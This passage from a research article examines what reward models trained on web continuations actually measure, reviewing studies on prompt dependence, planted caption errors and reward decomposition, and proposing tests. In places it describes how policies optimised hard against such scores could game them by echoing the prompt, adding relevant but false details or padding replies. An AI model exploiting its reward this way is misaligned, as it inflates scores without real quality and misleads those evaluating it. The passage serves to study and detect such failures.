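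Dou and colleagues relied more heavily on a contrastively pre-trained reward. Training with it raised the average score over 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 64.5% to 70.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, their reward measures how closely a response resembles a reference answer, which the policy doesn't see while it writes. A policy that managed to echo that answer would be giving a good reply. The reward model had also learned from human rankings before it was used to train the policies, so we can learn little from these gains about web continuations alone.

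No one has yet shown a policy learning to echo its prompt under a reward model trained on continuations, but no one has looked very hard. Fan and colleagues report their policies' accuracy but not how long the solutions became or how much of the problem they repeated. Their results rule out a policy that copies the problem and stops, at least for the passes they report, because it would get every answer wrong. But a policy could restate the problem before solving it without changing its accuracy. Fan and colleagues leave robustness under stronger optimisation to future work.

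## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A benchmark of response pairs can't show what the score measures, because it records only which response in each pair scored higher. Two reward models that order every benchmark pair the same way get the same accuracy, even if their scores differ in every other way. This is how the two image models trained on different edits could tie on one benchmark and differ on another.

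Benchmark rank also did not predict which of Li and colleagues' probes was more useful for best-of-N selection. Their 8B probe scored more than five points higher than the 2B probe on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that they use for comparisons. On the hard questions about photographs, the 8B probe's selections were 2.0 points more accurate than the 2B probe's when the smaller generator wrote the candidates, but 3.6 points less accurate when the larger one did. The untrained log-likelihood judge scored at least ten points below both probes on VL-RewardBench, yet it beat the 8B probe by 2.0 points on the larger generator's candidates. On two other sets of questions about images, MathVista and MMMU, a simple majority vote beat the probe by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Li and colleagues conclude that a probe's usefulness depends on the pool of candidates, especially on whether the most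 common answer in it can be trusted.

The paper compared only a few selectors, with one run each, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. It also cites a correlation above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench accuracy and best-of-N accuracy for judges that write out their verdicts. A benchmark may well separate good reward models from bad ones and still fail to rank those of similar quality.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found a related failure on text. They trained reward models with 1.7 billion parameters on human ratings, using two versions of the loss. One taught only the differences between responses to the same prompt, and the other also required a prompt's average score to match its average rating. The differences-only model was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each model kept the top 30% of a pool that spanned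 many prompts, the differences-only model's selection was rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. Benchmarks that compare responses within a prompt don't measure the offset c(x), which the loss of Fan and colleagues also leaves unconstrained before the centering penalty is added.

### Planted errors and harmless edits

The sharpest existing tests are in an appendix by Li and colleagues. They took pools of 16 captions from a policy and made altered copies of some captions, each with one planted error. Each pool got about three copies written by a language model and four made from templates. Every scorer they tried, trained or not, ranked the source caption above its altered copy at least 93% of the time.

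This rules out a score that only registers topic, since the two captions have the same topic, but it doesn't separate the other explanations. If the picture shows a red fence, "blue fence" is both wrong and less probable given the picture. It also has lower PMI, because blue fences are not much rarer than red ones in general. This kind of planted error depends on the context, like a wrong answer to an equation and unlike the bleach advice.

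The same test also shows why a scorer that detects an error may still not select more truthful captions. The source scored only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the pool's scores higher than its altered copy, and the captions that the scorers selected were no more truthful by the automatic check. If the rest of the variation in scores is normally distributed and unrelated to truth, a caption without the error would outscore an unrelated caption with it 58% of the time at a margin of 0.3, and 78% at 1.1. With 16 candidates, the selected caption often scored high for some other reason.

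Li and colleagues then made edits that kept the caption true. A scorer that responds only to truth should score the original higher about half the time. The log-likelihood judge scored it higher 91% of the time, almost as often as it rejected planted errors, so most of its success on planted errors could come from favoring the original wording. The 2B probe scored the original higher 51% of the time, so it can't simply be measuring likelihood, and a bias toward unedited text alone doesn't explain its success on planted errors.

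The 8B probe scored the original higher than the rewording only 29% of the time, which neither truth nor likelihood explains. Its scores on the benchmark rose with length, so the rewordings may have scored higher because they were longer, but Li and colleagues don't report the lengths. Unlike a network trained on web continuations, both probes were also trained on edited captions, so the planted errors resembled their training data.

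Even a harmless edit may change how specific a response is to its prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the response, which is close to measuring PMI. On 300 examples of helpfulness, mathematics and safety, the decoder scored a human-preferred response above a rewrite with the same facts in about 80% of cases. The paper interprets this as a sign that the decoder filters out style, but a score that depended only on the facts would not favour either version. A preference for the original is therefore evidence of predictability only if the edit preserves the clues to the prompt.

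### Splitting a score into two parts

Another approach is to ask how much of one response's lead over another would remain under a different prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, divide the lead into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. Write Δ(x) for the lead of response a over response b under the prompt x. The prompt-free part is the number Δ_free that satisfies

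$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta(x)-\Delta_{\text{free}})\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Subtracting Δ_free from the lead leaves the reward model with no preference between the two responses, on average over the prompts. The left side of the equation falls as Δ_free grows, so bisection can find the solution. The prompt-related part of the lead is the lead under the response's own prompt minus Δ_free. The method needs no second reward model.

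Averaging the raw scores would be simpler but can mislead. In an example from Mao and colleagues, one response scores a million under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, while its rival scores 0 under that prompt and 1 under the others. The first response averages 1,000 and its rival about 1, even though the first loses under 99.9% of prompts. The logistic function prevents a few extreme scores from deciding the result.

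In principle, the average should weight each prompt by how likely it is to produce both responses. When those probabilities are unavailable, Mao and colleagues give the response's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among other prompts. The result depends heavily on that fixed weight. Suppose a leads b by 4 under their own prompt and by 0 under all others. The prompt-free part is 2 if their own prompt has a weight of 0.5, but 0.4 if it has a weight of 0.1. A cleaner test of what the score measures would leave out their own prompt and report the leads under other prompts directly.

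Mao and colleagues swapped the prompts in two datasets that QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, had been trained on. The gaps between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values, so much of what it had learned from those comparisons evidently didn't depend on the prompt. Mao and colleagues then trained new reward models, postponing the comparisons where the part of the gap that didn't depend on the prompt was large. The table gives average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench, in per cent.

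| Training data and starting network | Standard training | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 public comparisons, Llama 8B | 72 | 82 |
| 300,000 public comparisons, Mistral 7B | 66 | 75 |
| Preferred response longer in 80% of pairs, Llama 1B | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Half the pairs also added with reversed labels and a length instruction, Llama 1B | 46.4 | 51.6 |

The added prompts in the last row ask for the longest or shortest possible answer, which justifies reversing the label. For a model that ignores prompts, the reversed labels contradict the original ones. Standard training on the original pairs alone reached 52.0%, so prioritising removed nearly all of the drop caused by the added data.

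These gains suggest that prompt-free preferences hurt reward models trained on human comparisons. They don't show that the prompt-related part measures correctness, since the bleach advice's PMI also comes from the prompt. Fan and colleagues' loss function already discourages prompt-free preferences, so a large prompt-free part in one of their networks would be surprising and would have to come from replies unlike the training text.

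In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the input to reward models trained to recognise correct mathematical solutions. When the models chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four test sets rose from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question and to 66.1% without it. Changing the numbers in the question or substituting another question moved the scores more than removing it did, so the scores did depend on the prompt when it contradicted the solution. Deleting a prompt therefore tests something different from replacing it, probably because a written solution usually repeats the important numbers and lets a reward model manage without the question.

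### Predictions for a network trained on continuations

Fan and colleagues' March 2026 paper reports none of these tests. The table lists proposed tests for their networks and what each view, in its strict form, predicts. In the table, "the advice" and "the courtesy" refer to replies from the jumper example.

| Test | Quality | Specificity | Predictability | Dependence on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
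| Regress the score on log p(y\|x), log p(y) and correctness | Correctness keeps an effect | Weights 1 and −1 | Weights 1 and 0 | Weights change with the negatives |
| Score detailed advice and a courtesy under their own prompt, then an unrelated one | Advice leads, then neither helps | Advice leads, then loses its lead | Courtesy leads both times | Advice loses its lead if negatives were off-topic |
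| Reword without changing the facts | No preference | Little preference | Original preferred | Depends on whether negatives were edited |
| Insert an echo of the question | No gain | Large gain | Small loss | Loss if negatives copied the prompt |
| Insert a relevant true detail | Gain | Gain | Loss | Gain if negatives lacked such details |
| Insert a relevant false detail | Loss | Gain | Loss | Loss if negatives had such errors |
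| Insert an irrelevant rare detail | No gain | About zero | Large loss | Loss if negatives had stray details |
| Replace a careful prefix with a careless one | Right answer keeps its lead | Lead shrinks and can reverse | Lead shrinks | Smaller effect with same-page negatives |
| Lengthen a reply without adding content | Little change | Little change | Loss with every token | Unsettled if length never varied |
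| Retrain with other negatives | Same order of replies | Same order | Same order | Order changes |
| Optimise hard, then check correctness | Both rise | Echoes and details, true or false | Short stock replies | Whatever the negatives lacked |

A real network may match one column on web text and another on chat replies, or a mixture of several, so the tests are most useful when run together on the same responses.

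### Regression on the two probabilities

The regression estimates how much the score rises with log p(y|x) and log p(y), measured in nats, and whether correctness explains anything further. It needs a separate constant for each prompt to absorb the offset. A network that ranked responses exactly by PMI would still not give weights of 1 and −1, because the centering penalty compresses high scores. It is therefore better to divide the weight on log p(y) by the weight on log p(y|x), which gives 0 if the score measures predictability and −1 if it measures specificity. Since the compression is uneven, an analyst should fit an increasing curve instead of a straight line, and include replies with low PMI, where the ideal score under the penalty still varies.

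Length is a serious confound. Both log-probabilities fall as replies get longer, so they are correlated and the regression can't reliably separate their effects. Using replies of equal length to the same prompt would help. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* objects to treating reward-model biases as simple linear correlations. For example, a score that rises with length and then falls could have no linear correlation with length, and the regression might wrongly attribute the effect to correctness.

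p(y) is hard to estimate. A language model without a prompt treats the reply as the opening of a document, and few documents open with advice about a stain. Averaging p(y|x) over sampled prompts is closer to the definition, but a few matching prompts dominate that average. The plain advice has probability 2⁻³⁰ after the jumper question and 2⁻⁴⁵ in the corpus. If only prompts like the jumper question led to this advice, they would make up one prompt in 32,768. A sample of 1,000 prompts would then miss them all 97% of the time and give far too low an estimate of p(y).

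A remaining effect of correctness could also come from errors in the probability estimates. If the language model used for the estimates can't solve an equation, it assigns too low a probability to the right answer, and the regression then attributes to correctness an effect that is really due to predictability or specificity. The analyst should therefore take the probabilities from the network the reward model started from, and include questions with a popular wrong answer. On such questions the right answer has little or no advantage in PMI, so if the reward model still clearly prefers it, that would be better evidence that the model measures quality.

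### Changing the prompt

Scoring one answer under its own prompt and under an unrelated one can't separate specificity from predictability. For prompts x and x′,

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)-\text{PMI}(x',y)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x'),$$

because log p(y) is the same in both cases. Both views predict the same fall, and so does any sensible measure of quality. The free offset can also move every score under one of the prompts up or down.

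Comparing two replies under each prompt avoids both problems. Suppose an unrelated prompt has no effect on the probability of either the courtesy or the detailed advice. Predictability then puts the courtesy 64 bits ahead, the difference in their marginal probabilities, while PMI gives a tie. (Most unrelated prompts make advice about wool less likely than it is in the corpus as a whole, so PMI would put the courtesy somewhat ahead as well.)

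The unrelated prompts need controls. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescore each response under wrong prompts, under one fixed generic instruction, and under three paraphrases of the original prompt. The paraphrases show how much the score moves when the meaning stays the same. For a mathematical reply, the wrong prompts should include other exercises on the same topic, because a network can detect an unrelated one from vocabulary alone. Networks trained on continuations saw mismatched prompts in nearly all their training pairs, but they never saw an empty prompt, because every prefix had exactly 512 tokens.

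The careless-prefix test should use the same right and wrong answers after two versions of a question, one cleanly written and one with slips. The most informative prefixes are only slightly careless, because the two views then favor different answers. In the earlier calculation, 60% of answers after such a prefix were right, against 70% in the corpus. Specificity put the right answer 0.44 nats behind the wrong one, whereas predictability puts it 0.41 nats ahead.

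Careless writing also changes the expected style of the reply. This matters less if the right and wrong answers share a style, because the test uses only the difference between their scores. The slips must not change the question, or the wrong answer may become right. A null result would be hard to interpret, because Fan and colleagues' choice of pages and negatives should weaken the effect even if the score measures specificity.

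### Changing the response

The insertion tests add one sentence to a correct answer. For the jumper question, the added sentence could repeat the question, say truthfully that rubbing mats wool, say falsely that bleach is safe for wool, or give the writer's house number. The most important comparison is between the true and false details. If both raise the score by about the same amount, the score reflects relevance to the prompt rather than factual accuracy.

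*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Its reward model, trained to give consistent scores as a reply unfolds, scored five answers to the question of Italy's capital. "Rome" scored highest. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, but it partly recovered once the phrase was complete. With "also known as The City of Love", the score fell. The pattern fits a measure of quality that also penalises unnecessary words. But it comes from a single question, and predictability could explain much of it, because the false nickname is rarer after "Rome" than the true one.

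The true and false details should therefore have similar probabilities, both after the prompt and in general. The experimenter can check this with a language model before the test. Each insertion also makes the reply longer, so the comparison needs a bland sentence of the same length as a control. An echo at the start leaves almost no PMI for the rest of the answer to add, so the experimenter should also test it at the end.

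A separate length test can compare short and long versions of a reply with the same content, though padding can make a reply tedious and a longer explanation usually adds content. It is more important to test several networks. In the probes of Li and colleagues, accuracy on the length-sensitive category was around 96.7% for the 2B network and 56.9% for the 8B one across eight random seeds. Accuracy varied little between seeds, so the difference came from the networks rather than from chance in training, and a result from one starting network may not hold for another.

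### Changing the training

Retraining the reward model with different negatives is the most direct test of how much depends on them. One version would get negatives only from other documents, another only from the same page, and a third would also get copies of the prefix. The experimenter would then compare how the three versions rank the same replies, including the insertions. If training with copied prefixes moves the echo to the bottom and the other replies keep their order, the negatives control how the model treats echoing but perhaps not other features.

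The positives, the number of updates and the number of comparisons should stay fixed. This is hard to do, and the sentence-boundary experiment by Fan and colleagues changed more than the cut. Harder negatives may also slow learning, so two versions can differ after 220 updates even if they would eventually agree. Training the scoring layer with several seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Optimiser settings are a smaller worry for image probes. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, temperature and weight decay, and choosing among them changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 points. They trained only a scoring layer, though, and training a whole network may be less stable.

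For the optimisation test, the policy should train against the score for much longer than in Fan and colleagues' runs, with several penalty strengths and room for long replies. An answer key not used in the reward would measure correctness throughout training, not only at the best pass. Recording the replies' length, how much of the prompt they repeat and how similar they are across prompts would also help. The KL divergence from the starting policy can be used to compare how hard each method optimises. Selecting the best of 32 moves a policy by at most log 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5 nats, while reinforcement learning can move it much further.

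Policies also improved in the earlier controls with an untrained scoring layer and with randomly ordered pairs, so rising correctness would not be enough to support the quality view. The experiment needs both controls and a run with log-likelihood as the reward. It also needs tasks outside mathematics where the correct answer is not automatically the more specific one, such as questions with a well-known misconception.
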